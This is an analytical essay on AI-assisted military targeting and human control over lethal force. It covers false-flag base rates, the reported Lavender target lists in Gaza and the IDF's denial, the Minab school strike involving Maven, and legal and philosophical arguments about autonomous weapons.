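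The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common fighters are. If 20,000 of the 100,000 men were fighters and the error rates stayed the same, 82 per cent of the flags would be right. A system that does well among men near the front line could therefore do badly in a quiet town. With only 2,000 fighters, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent for 90 per cent of the flags to be right.

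Even a system that detects a proxy perfectly can misidentify many civilians as fighters. Suppose all 2,000 fighters carry rifles, and so do 10 per cent of the 98,000 other men. A system that detected rifles without error would flag 2,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so only 17 per cent of the people it flagged would be fighters.

The careful reviewer also succeeds only if she can tell many of the falsely flagged men from fighters. The 4,900 are civilians, such as mechanics, brothers and shopkeepers, whom the system flagged because their movements and phone calls resemble those of fighters. If she sees only the data that the system used, they may look suspicious to her too. She needs information the system didn't have, such as a neighbour's account or a view of the man at work. She also needs time, since reviewing 6,700 names at ten minutes each would take more than 1,100 hours.

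### The case for machine restraint

A robot can wait to see whether a man is pulling out a phone or a pistol without risking a soldier's life, so its owners can set it to hold fire until someone has shot, or never to fire in its own defence. Oleg Fedorishin, who directs research at the Ukrainian robot maker DevDroid, says in Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre* that a soldier who appears to be surrendering may set off a grenade as his captors approach, but that a robot captor would at worst be destroyed.

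This is a strong argument for keeping people out of danger, but it does not show that a machine should make the decision. An operator several kilometres away is as safe as the software and can also wait before firing. In 2010 Houston Cantwell was flying one of two F-16s escorting an American convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from four directions in a town. He told *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that the rules allowed the pilots to bomb the buildings, but they held back because they feared killing civilians. They could see that no vehicles were exploding, and a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. Being outside the convoy made it easier for the pilots to wait. Autonomy has an advantage over remote control mainly when communications fail or events move too fast for the operator. A robot guarding other people also can't wait without putting them at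 risk.

Machines have other advantages that do not depend on distance. A system can search every target's surroundings for protected sites equally thoroughly at any hour, and designers can program it not to fire whenever it detects a medical emblem or raised hands. Like a human veto, this rule could do good even if it were sometimes wrong, and a person could review the attacks it blocked.

Whether such checks reduce deaths also depends on how commanders use the time saved. David Deptula, a retired American general who welcomes the tools, says approval for some strikes in Syria in 2015 could take over 45 days. Faster vetting might let the same staff examine each target more carefully, or attack more targets with the same care. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help armies protect civilians, but sees a tension between speed and thoroughly assessing who is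 present. Deptula would not use these tools in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day.

### What armies have tried in the field

The most relevant experience so far comes from Ukraine. In January 2026 DevDroid published a video of three Russian soldiers, one of them bleeding, who left a shelter with their hands up, took off their equipment and lay down in front of a ground robot with a machine gun. Nobody has independently verified the video. *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) explains that the robot had AI-supported target acquisition, but a human could operate it from a distance. B1 TV's *Războiul viitorului. Doi soldați ruși s-au predat unor roboți ucraineni* describes another surrender, in which an operator several kilometres away controlled the machines.

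In these cases, an operator watching through a camera probably recognized the surrender. They are evidence that people can make this judgement remotely, but little evidence about whether software can. They are also selectively published, because armies and manufacturers have an incentive to release footage of a successful capture but not of an operator missing a man's signal.

Russian soldiers' surrenders to drones suggest that the signals can be simpler than Sparrow feared. Soldiers have held up written messages to drone cameras and followed instructions that drones dropped or broadcast, and in 2022 Ukraine released a video explaining how to surrender to one. An army can create a convention and teach it to its enemies, which would make surrender easier for software to recognise too. The convention does not help people who never get a chance to use it. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now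 battling on Ukraine’s front line*, describes how drone operators used three armed aircraft and two ground robots to kill five Russian soldiers who were hiding in buildings behind Ukrainian lines and had not heard the machines coming.

Armed forces have also tested decision-support software in exercises. In June 2025 an American air force squadron in Nevada tried an AI tool that gives targeting teams recommendations in real time. Its stated aims were to reduce the teams' mental workload and speed up their work, but a tool could do both and still flag the wrong people.

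Researchers could test what such systems miss outside of war. They could use drones to film actors in several countries as they surrender with one arm, limp on a crutch, lie wounded, or carry a rifle on their back while herding sheep. They could then show the same film to software and to soldiers, and publish the error rates for each kind of person. The results would provide the human baseline that Arkin's standard requires and show which of the four causes is responsible for the software's mistakes.

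## Strikes, shootings and target lists in the record

Unlike researchers who test people and software on staged film, people who study real attacks have no set of right answers to check against. The public learns about these attacks from journalists, inquiries and courts, usually after someone has died, and much of the information comes from anonymous officials. Real cases can still show where a fact about a person or place was lost, whether before anyone recorded it, between two databases, or in the judgement of someone looking at a screen.

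### Signature strikes

In its drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, the United States attacked some people because it believed it knew who they were. It attacked others without knowing their names, because they behaved as fighters do. In this second kind of attack, called a *signature strike*, analysts decide which pattern of behaviour marks a fighter and then look for people who fit it, such as armed men driving together to a compound that insurgents use.

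The laws of war do not require soldiers to know an enemy's name, so they can shoot back at an unidentified man who is firing a mortar at them. The difficulty grows as the signature, the behavior used to identify a target, moves further from fighting. A man who buries a bomb beside a road is taking a direct part in hostilities, but visiting a known fighter three times in a week is only some evidence of a man's role. An army that attacks on that evidence alone may still kill a civilian, even if it has tracked his movements perfectly.

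Software can look for such patterns in a whole population. In the autumn of 2015 Israel faced a wave of attacks, mainly by teenagers who belonged to no armed group, so there was no organization to infiltrate. In a 2026 article in *Big Data & Society*, the sociologist Ori Schwarz describes how Israel's security service built a model that gave Palestinian teenagers risk scores based on their locations, posts, likes and new online contacts. Human analysts contributed some of the signs, including a new haircut, because attackers had often gotten one shortly before an attack.

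The model led to hundreds of preventive arrests. Most teenagers who get a haircut are not about to attack anyone, so a haircut could be a useful sign only in combination with others. An interrogator could at least question a teenager the model had wrongly picked out and let him go. Schwarz argues that in Gaza the army extended the same approach to lists of people to kill.

### What *+972 Magazine* reported about Lavender

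The best-known account of such a list is by Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. It concerns the first weeks of the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Abraham relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who said they had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. He names none of them. They described a process with four steps:

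1. A program called Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. Everyone above a threshold became a proposed target. This produced as many as 37,000 names, including people of low rank.
3. An officer checked that the person was male. The armed groups had no known female operatives, so the officers treated a woman on the list as an error. They spent about 20 seconds on each name.
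4. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the man and alerted the army when he reached his home, which the army then bombed.

The basis for the score is less clear than many retellings suggest. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had proposed a machine of this kind in a 2021 book published under a pen name. Common Dreams quotes his examples of useful features: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing addresses often. These examples come from the book, not from a description of Lavender itself.

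If Lavender did use such features, the war would have changed their meaning. Changing address often may be unusual in peacetime, but once the bombing had driven most people in Gaza from their homes, it would have been weak evidence about any of them. A developer would have to notice this and retrain the model or drop the feature.

According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a sample of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The rest included people with only a loose connection to the armed groups, or none. After this check, two weeks into the war, the army let officers use the list without examining each name. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were errors. This figure already accounts for how rare fighters are in the population, because the error rate was measured among the names on the list rather than among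 all civilians.

But the 10 per cent rate could understate the number of civilians. Schwarz writes that the 37,000 included non-combatants and people who worked for Gaza's Hamas-run government. If the checkers accepted anyone who belonged to Hamas in some way, they would have counted a ministry clerk as correct, although under the ICRC's guidance he is a civilian unless he fights. The rate also depends on the score needed to become a target. Schwarz reports that the army considered lower-probability targets during the war, and people with lower scores would more often have been innocent.

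The 20-second check could not have corrected much of this, because in that time an officer may be able to tell that a person is a man, but not that he drives a bread van. At that speed, one officer working without a break could check 37,000 names in less than nine days.

The officers could have used the number of women they removed from the list to keep a running estimate of how many wrongly flagged men remained on it. If Lavender wrongly flagged men as often as women, roughly one equally innocent man stayed on the list for every woman removed. Abraham's sources describe the check only as a way to remove the women.

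### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a reply to the *Guardian*. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In a statement to the *Washington Post*, which *The New Zealand Herald* reprinted, the IDF said its tools had made targeting more accurate and had minimized collateral damage.

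| | Officers quoted by Abraham | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores residents | A database that brings intelligence sources together |
| What the names are | Targets, with almost no further checking | Not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack |
| What a person checks | That the target is male, in about 20 seconds | Each target independently, against the law and the army's own directives |
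| Civilians expected to die | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior operative | Assessed separately for each strike, never by category |

Some of the IDF's and the officers' statements could both be true, because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they say people did. Analysts under pressure to produce thousands of targets can ignore a rule that they must examine each one. The disagreement about prediction is harder to reconcile, because a score for how likely a man is to belong to Hamas is a prediction in any ordinary sense.

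Schwarz's interviews with Israeli reserve officers who knew the targeting systems partly support both sides. One officer described a computer that compared 10,000 suspects with known targets and ranked them for analysts to check. He insisted that no machine decided anything. That may be true, but the software he described estimates whether a person is a target, which is close to what the IDF denies.

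The interviews, however, support the army on human checking more than Abraham's account does. Officers told Schwarz that an analyst had to defend each target before someone more senior, with legal advisers present, and explain how the evidence fitted together. Analysts abandoned many systems because they distrusted bare probabilities. The developers of one system got around this by showing that a respected former intelligence officer had already looked at a target. Analysts accepted her judgement, but started from scratch when they were told that a name came from "just the model".

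This is quite unlike the behaviour of the laboratory volunteers who gave way to a robot's random advice. It may also describe a different kind of work, since Israel used one family of systems for buildings and another for people, and Schwarz's interviewees discussed both. An analyst who argued for an hour about a suspected rocket store in 2022 might have spent 20 seconds on a junior suspect in October 2023. One interviewee admitted that analysts are sometimes negligent and approve a target because they are tired.

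The same article cites two reported errors that people caught. In one, software mistook a list of high-school students sitting an exam for a list of potential militants, which could have made suspects of about 1,000 teenagers. In the other, an officer noticed that a machine translation of an intercepted phone call had wrongly incriminated someone. Both show that a human reviewer can supply context that software has missed, but the officer found the second error by chance, and it is unknown how many similar mistranslations no one read.

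RUSI, a British defence institute, points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems. Wolf, who analyses Lavender as a legal example, says the facts are debated and avoids implying that the army used the system as Abraham describes.

### Where the wrong man can enter the list

Wolf's analysis is useful whether or not the report is accurate, because it separates the places where a targeting process can go wrong. An army has to decide which class of people it may lawfully attack, choose a method for recognizing them, choose the features to look for, apply these to each person, and then find the person it has selected. A civilian can die because of a mistake at any of these points:

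- The army wrongly decides that everyone on Hamas's payroll is a lawful target. Software that then identifies a payroll clerk correctly has selected a civilian.
- It chooses to classify people from data alone, when soldiers who met them could have seen that they were harmless.
- It treats membership of a WhatsApp group as a sign of membership of Hamas, although the group is for parents at a school.
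- The features are sensible, but a bad translation puts the wrong man into the class.
- The man really is a fighter, but his brother is now carrying his phone.

A person who reviews a name on a screen has a chance to catch mainly the fourth of these mistakes. Others made the legal decision and chose the features before the name appeared, and the phone changes hands after her review. Wolf therefore argues that armies must take precautions throughout the process, including some that do not depend on the operator.

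He also notes that software of this kind adds a step. Soldiers who meet a man in enemy uniform only have to classify him, and a team sent after a particular commander only has to identify him. A system like Lavender would classify a man from his data while nobody is looking at him, so the army would still have to find him later. If 90 per cent of the names were right, and the army correctly identified the man named 90 per cent of the time, only 81 per cent of the attacks would be aimed at a real operative, assuming the errors were independent.

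The law lets an army weigh the military disadvantage of checking, which here includes the real fighters who escape when it demands better evidence. But this is a strange reason to check for only 20 seconds, because a lowest-ranking fighter asleep at home is usually the least urgent target an army has.

### Accuracy and the number of attacks

Critics have mostly focused on error. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that people wrongly regard decision-support systems as harmless aids. They interpret the reported Israeli practice as one in which software helps identify, select and nominate targets, which can reduce or even remove human involvement in legally significant decisions.

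Schwarz makes a different criticism, which would apply even to software that never made a mistake. His interviewees said AI mainly sped up target production. The former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi claimed that in a 2021 conflict the AI produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts working by hand had produced 50 a year. One officer told Schwarz he had run a live comparison in which the AI was right more often than intelligence officers, who would have bombed more innocent people.

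Suppose both claims are true, and take invented error rates of 20 per cent for people and 10 per cent for the software. Analysts who produce 50 targets a year would make ten mistakes a year, and the software would make ten on its first day. An army that switched to the software would kill fewer civilians if it attacked only as often as before, but many more if it attacked everything on the list. According to RUSI's article, the evidence suggests that the purpose of the Israeli tools is speed more than accuracy.

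The IDF could answer that an army at war should attack more lawful targets if it can find them, and that each attack has to be judged separately. That is roughly how the law works, but it makes the number of civilians the army will accept killing in each attack very important. If a bomb kills a fighter at home along with five relatives, five of the six dead are civilians even though the software identified him correctly.

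Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* derives the same overall proportion from Israel's own military data up to May 2025, with civilians making up five out of six Palestinians killed, or 83 per cent. The figure can't be read as Lavender's error rate, because it covers the whole war, including ground fighting, and an army could produce it with either a perfect target list or a very bad one.

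Schwarz adds that the data gave officers trained to attack only lawful targets, and the lawyers who had to approve those targets, a specific reason for attacking each man or building. In his view this made destruction on such a scale easier to accept, because everybody involved could point to a file. This is an interpretation, and he concedes that the killing had political causes and that software alone did not cause it. His argument complicates the hope that facts about individuals will restrain an army, because such facts can also be used to put a person on a target list.

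### The school in Minab

The most important inquiries of 2026 concern a strike on a school, and the missing facts were about the people inside. On 28 February, the first day of the American war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites unnamed officials directly involved in the investigation, who described a series of smaller failures rather than a single disastrous decision.

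Years earlier, American intelligence had classified the site as part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. That had once been correct, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch, painted walls and markings for children's games. At least one analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, where the site remained a military facility.

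In February 2026 staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, entered the site and other possible targets into the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan attacks. The recommended targets for the first day included the school. The officials said work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

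Some staff expected Maven to warn them of stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The staff seem to have thought Maven was checking the data, while Palantir thought this was the government's job.

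The staff apparently assumed the entry was sound because there was no warning. The laboratory studies did not test this error of omission.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. The officials said such reviews had been routine but not compulsory, and that it was unclear whether one would have raised the alarm. A review that included a recent satellite image might well have done so, since the football pitch had been visible for years.

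The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided independently to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. His account places more responsibility on the people than on the software. An analyst had already seen the relevant fact, but the attack went ahead because nobody connected it to the decision to strike.

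Software might have made the connection. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the *Los Angeles Times* that it had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has said how many anomalies it caught, how serious they were or how many it missed.

### What the UN mission concluded

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran judged the strike more harshly. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* summarizes the mission's September 2026 report, which found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out an indiscriminate attack, a war crime. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, and it considered the building clearly identifiable as civilian.

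Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that according to the mission the United States intentionally targeted the school building, meaning that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at and were not meant for the base next door. It does not mean that the planners knew they were attacking a school. The mission accused them of recklessness, saying they knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and went ahead.

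The mission and the Pentagon officials also describe the intelligence differently. The mission says that the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify this adequately. The officials, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, spoke of an outdated classification of the site. Both could be true, but they would be different mistakes. An analyst can correct an old entry about a building by looking at a photograph, but she needs a recent and reliable source to confirm that a particular man is inside. Even if the commander had been there, planners would still have had to consider who else was there, because the law forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians.

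The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon says its investigation is continuing and has declined to comment on the UN report. A senior official told the *Los Angeles Times* that the United States does not target civilians, and President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The officials who described the inquiry said it had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, again from unnamed sources, that Hegseth's advisers planned to delay its release until after the elections at the earliest.

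The same UN report covers a second strike that day, which hit a sports centre in the town of Lamerd and killed or injured 22 civilians. The mission concluded that this attack was also indiscriminate. Central Command had said in March that its forces launched no strikes into Lamerd that day.

### Misjudgements by people

People also misread facts when no program recommends the target. In February 2010, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, American forces watched a group of vehicles by drone for hours, mistook the civilian passengers for insurgents and attacked them. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because of another misidentification. The Biden administration then built up the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut.

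In both cases the attackers had far more time than the soldiers at a checkpoint. But hours of video help only if the people watching are willing to change their minds. Once a crew believes it is following insurgents, confirmation bias can make an ordinary roadside stop look like preparation for an attack. A second observer who has not heard the first one's theory might help more than another hour of video.

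In May 2020 Israeli police in Jerusalem shot dead Iyad al-Hallaq, an unarmed autistic man who had run away from them. They wrongly suspected that he was an attacker. Running away or failing to stop is weak evidence against someone who may not understand what the police want. In 2023 a court acquitted the officer who killed him. The court ruled on the officer's criminal guilt, which leaves open whether better training or a slower approach would have kept al-Hallaq alive.

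A UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in the Ukrainian region of Kherson. Russia denies targeting civilians. The operators steer small drones by live video, so they control the drone until the last moment and see the person they are about to hit up close. If the commission is right, they saw who their victims were and attacked anyway, and sharper cameras or more time to decide would not have protected those people.

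### Attacks that nobody investigates

These cases don't show how often force is used wrongly. The *Los Angeles Times* reports more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran war, and the UN mission condemned two strikes. The mission did not examine every target, so the other strikes were not necessarily sound. The two it condemned may not be typical either, because a destroyed school draws investigators from around the world, while the army may count a man killed alone in a house as a fighter without anyone having checked.

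Correct decisions not to strike leave even less of a trace. When an analyst notices a playground and removes a building from a target list, no journalist will ask her about it. To find out how often this happens, an army would have to draw a random sample from every target its staff considered, including those they rejected, and let independent investigators establish what was really there. The investigators would also need to know which facts were on the screen at the time and which person or system had put them there. The army could then compare targets that went through Maven with targets that staff had prepared by hand. Neither the Pentagon nor the IDF has published such a sample.

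## The case for human control that rests on context

Staff at US Central Command approved the strike on Minab, apparently without realizing that the building was a school. Critics of autonomous weapons nevertheless often argue that people must make such decisions, because machines miss context. In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Some facts about a person, such as surrender, decide whether anyone may use force against him.
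2. Machines miss these facts.
3. Humans detect them and act on them.
4. So a human must decide whether to use force.

### The premises and the inference

Surrender is enough to make the first premise true, but which other facts are decisive depends on the standard. An enemy soldier's motives hardly matter under the law of war, but whether he had a choice may matter a great deal on McMahan's theory. This is a problem for the argument. Developers can hope to train software to recognize raised hands, which are easy to see. Software would have difficulty detecting that gunmen are holding a man's children, but the soldiers he is walking towards usually can't find this out either.

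The second premise holds only for particular facts and systems. Machines handle some facts, such as old convictions, very well. A detector with no label for surrender will miss every surrender until its developers add that label. Anyone who relies on this premise has to say which system misses which fact, and check again when the software changes.

The third premise is the weakest as a generalization. Trainee officers shot most of the people who held an unusual camera, and most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. One analyst had noticed that the site in Minab had changed, but the strike went ahead. But some judges may have beaten the algorithm, and operators watching through cameras have probably recognized real surrenders. People sometimes see what software misses, though not reliably enough to support the general claim that humans do.

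Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because they don't establish when the human must decide, or whether she needs the power to order an attack or only to stop one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that software wrongly approves attacks on 5 per cent of protected people, and a human reviewer on 10 per cent. Although the reviewer is worse than the software, requiring approval from both means the army attacks only 0.5 per cent of protected people (0.05 × 0.10), if their mistakes are independent. But more real attackers escape. If the software and the reviewer each wrongly reject attacks on 10 per cent of real attackers, together they reject 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

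So a person with a veto can be useful even if she is less accurate than the machine, provided she catches different mistakes. If she sees only the data that the software used, or approves whatever it approves, the figure rises back towards 5 per cent. A second program with a different sensor might also catch different mistakes, so the calculation supports having an independent check, but not necessarily a human one.

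A conditional conclusion is easier to defend. If a decisive fact is likely to arise that a person could recognize but a machine could not, nobody should let the machine attack people unless someone can learn the fact and stop the attack.

### Four reasons for wanting a human

People who support human control over decisions to use force have different reasons for doing so. The simplest is that humans make fewer deadly mistakes than machines do about whom they may attack. This is an empirical claim about particular people and systems, and it would be false of a machine that made no such mistakes.

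Another reason for human control is that the law requires a human evaluation. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, said that the rules of war "require context-specific judgements by combatants". He asked how wounded soldiers would be spared if nobody was there to recognize that they were out of the fight. As Reuters notes, the law places its duties on states and individuals, not machines, so a person has to apply it. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) argues that applying the law becomes difficult when the user does not choose the specific target.

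A commander might reply that she can apply the law in advance. If she knows that a weapon attacks only tanks, there are no civilians in the valley and the weapon will switch itself off in an hour, she has evaluated the attack without looking at each tank. The ICRC accepts something like this and does not insist that a human evaluate every target. Laurent Gisel, who heads its unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, told AFP in *Robots tueurs* (2026) that sailors under missile attack supervise their automatic defences but do not approve each shot, and that the risk to civilians on the high seas is limited.

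For weapons that target people, the ICRC relies largely on a different argument. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including attacks on wounded or surrendering fighters. Because this argument depends on the level of risk, better machines would weaken it.

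Only part of the legal argument for human control would still apply if a machine could identify every fighter correctly. An attacker must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Reasonable commanders disagree about that, so developers would have no agreed set of correct answers to show that a machine's judgements were perfect. A person would still have to make the judgement and be accountable for it.

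Some philosophers would object even to a machine that never misidentified anyone. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defend one such objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). On this view, a person who kills should do so for the right reasons, such as stopping the target from murdering someone, and a machine has no reasons at all. A soldier who hates foreigners and is delighted that he may lawfully shoot one seems to act worse than a soldier who reluctantly shoots the same man to save a comrade. A machine that shot the man would not be acting out of hatred, but it would not be acting for the sake of the comrade either.

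In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller replies that such critics treat the weapon as if it were a person. The weapon only carries out rules that people gave it, so it doesn't decide anything. When it kills someone, the people who determined what it would target have decided to kill, and they may have had good reasons.

His reply is fairly convincing for an accurate machine. Suppose an officer sets a turret to stop attackers, and it fires only at attackers. Her reason then applies to everyone it kills, even though she never thought about any of them individually. If the turret shoots a shepherd, nobody had a reason to kill him, but that is also a failure of accuracy. A defender of the objection could make the weaker claim that the absence of reasons counts against a killing but doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Most people would probably still prefer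 an accurate machine to a well-meaning soldier who was more likely to shoot them by mistake.

The last reason is that an attacker owes individual consideration to the person he may kill. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who wrote that each use of lethal force "requires that a human being should decide afresh whether to cross that threshold". Heyns thought this requirement applied even if the machine was more accurate. Gisel objects that these weapons reduce a human being to data.

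Human consideration can change the result for a person when it leads to mercy, as when Orwell spared a man who was holding up his trousers. Designers can program a machine to spare children or anyone who is unarmed, but they would not have thought to include such a case. The benefit is real, although an army could not rely on it. Requiring that a person be considered rather than treated as data would rule out many decisions that humans already make, since a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a name treats the man as data too.

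### Artillery and mines

Artillery crews often shell a position without seeing the people in it. If those people are owed individual consideration before anyone may kill them, ordinary artillery and most bombing seem wrong too. Heller similarly argues that moral objections to autonomous weapons depend on a romantic picture of war in which most killing happens face to face.

Defenders of individual consideration could accept this and say that armies should use artillery only when they have no better choice. Or they could weaken the demand and require only that someone consider this particular group of people at about this time. The artillery crew's fire would then meet the demand, because an officer has a reason to shell this trench now. But a drone strike would also meet it if she orders the strike against four trucks she has just watched, even if the drone steers itself for the last kilometre.

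The UN expert group drew a similar line. On the last day of the September talks, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded his understanding of the new characterization. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and a category from which the system picks its own targets. A system that picks targets within a category still falls under the characterization. The turret at the checkpoint is such a system, but the drone sent after four known trucks may not be.

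Anti-personnel mines do not meet even the weaker demand. Gisel calls them an old form of autonomous weapon, because the person who lays a mine cannot know whether a fighter or a civilian will step on it. Many states have banned them. Gisel says the ban exists because mines are indiscriminate, so it may reflect only a concern about accuracy rather than an objection to machine killing as such.

We can separate the two concerns with an imaginary mine that, without error, explodes only under enemy soldiers who are able to fight and have not surrendered. Someone who would still ban it must believe that killing requires a human reason or individual consideration, while someone who would allow it was worried about accuracy. I expect intuitions to divide, and the actual treaty can't settle the matter.

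| Reason for human control | Would a perfectly accurate machine defeat it? | Does it condemn artillery? | Does it condemn anti-personnel mines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make fewer mistakes | Yes | Only where it is likely to hit too many of the wrong people | Ordinary ones, yes; the imaginary one, no |
| The law requires a human evaluation | In part; someone must still judge what civilian harm is excessive | No, if someone evaluates the attack before firing | Usually, because the user cannot know whom they will hit |
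| A killer must act for the right reasons | No | Probably not; an officer has a reason to shell this position | Yes, unless a general reason for laying them is enough |
| The target is owed individual consideration | No | Yes, unless considering the group is enough | Yes |

### Heller's reply about human soldiers

Heller's larger complaint is that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls his anger and fear, and reliably does what he has decided to do. He cites decades of psychological research on biases, fatigue and emotion, all of which get worse under danger and uncertainty. He thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do. He also argues that the law requires less understanding of other people's intentions than critics assume.

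He is right to compare machines with real soldiers rather than idealized ones. The experiments with police and cadets show how far people fall short of that ideal, so anyone who defends human control on grounds of accuracy has to use the error rates of real people. But machines must also be judged on their actual performance. A prediction that weapons will one day do better is no reason to trust one that an army wants to use this year, and armies have published little that would allow a fair comparison.

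Heller's point that people write the targeting rules also supports arguments both for and against human control. An engineer in an office is not frightened or exhausted, which is an advantage over a soldier under fire. But she can still choose a bad proxy or fail to account for deaf people, and the weapon will then repeat her mistake wherever the army uses it. Soldiers make separate mistakes, and one soldier may notice what another has missed.

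The argument from compassion is harder to settle. Heller argues that compassion is irrelevant to legal compliance, does less good in combat than anger and stress do harm, and can itself lead to bad outcomes. All this may be true, but legal compliance is not the only standard. If Scharre was right about the law, a machine that complied with it perfectly might have shot the little girl his team spared, unless its designers had set a stricter rule.

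The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that democratic governments may find it easier to go to war if machines replace soldiers and also kill fewer civilians. This objection does not rest on context, and he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. A more accurate weapon could therefore kill fewer people in each attack but, like faster target production, increase the number of attacks.

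### Wood's reply about the law

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, answers critics who think that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot read subtle cues. The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish lawful targets from people and objects that the law protects. Wood argues that the principle governs how armies use a weapon and does not require the weapon itself to be able to make that distinction.

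His argument starts with wars between uniformed armies, where much of the fighting aims to destroy equipment. Telling a tank from a bus is a matter of recognizing objects. An autonomous anti-tank weapon that may mistake construction vehicles for tanks is not unlawful everywhere, but a commander who knows there are construction sites nearby has to weigh the risk, look for a more discriminating weapon and perhaps not attack at all.

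Wood points out that the law protects someone who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, so soldiers do not have to discover anyone's secret intentions. People can lay down their weapons and raise their hands, show a white flag or call out. He adds that an aircraft can waggle its wings, although Sparrow thought that aircraft in combat had no widely accepted signal. Wood says that machines can reliably recognize such signals and that some weapons already do.

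Wounds are often less visible, and Wood compares what different soldiers can notice. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and see that he has lost his weapon. A helicopter or artillery crew usually can't. The treaty protects people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, and under a rule from a trial after the Second World War, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them. So the law does not require a pilot to notice what only the infantryman could see. Wood concludes that it does not require an autonomous weapon to do so either.

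This defeats the claim that a weapon is unlawful merely because it misses cues. It gives weaker support to the claim that armies may freely replace someone who can see the cues with a weapon that can't detect them. Earlier choices partly determine what information is reasonably available. If an army could send a drone with a live video link but sends one without it, the army has made the information unavailable to itself, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies when it makes that choice. Wood could answer that the express duty to choose weapons carefully is about harm to civilians. The treaty is less explicit about choosing a weapon that will recognize a wounded soldier, which may be a gap in the law.

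Timing also weakens the comparison with artillery. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, whereas some autonomous weapons can search an area for much longer. Gisel points out that a fighter may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon and before it fires. The commander's original information becomes less reliable as that interval grows.

It is also unclear whose information counts. Suppose the weapon's camera records a man's raised hands, but its software ignores them and nobody is watching the video. The commander does not know he is surrendering, although her equipment has the evidence. A court could reasonably ask why she used a weapon that recorded his raised hands but did not take them into account.

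Wood's case is most convincing where fighters wear uniforms. He distinguishes such wars from conflicts in which fighters are hard to tell from civilians. In those conflicts, software that matches uniforms can't help determine whether a shepherd is a fighter.

### What control would have to include

If humans should control decisions to use force because machines miss certain facts, a human is useful only when she can supply those facts. This leads to four requirements.

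The human operator needs access to the facts the software is missing, and a summary of the software's own data is not enough. She can catch a surrender only if she can see the target until the last moment when she can still stop the attack. She needs a recent photograph to catch an outdated entry, and someone who speaks the language to catch a bad translation.

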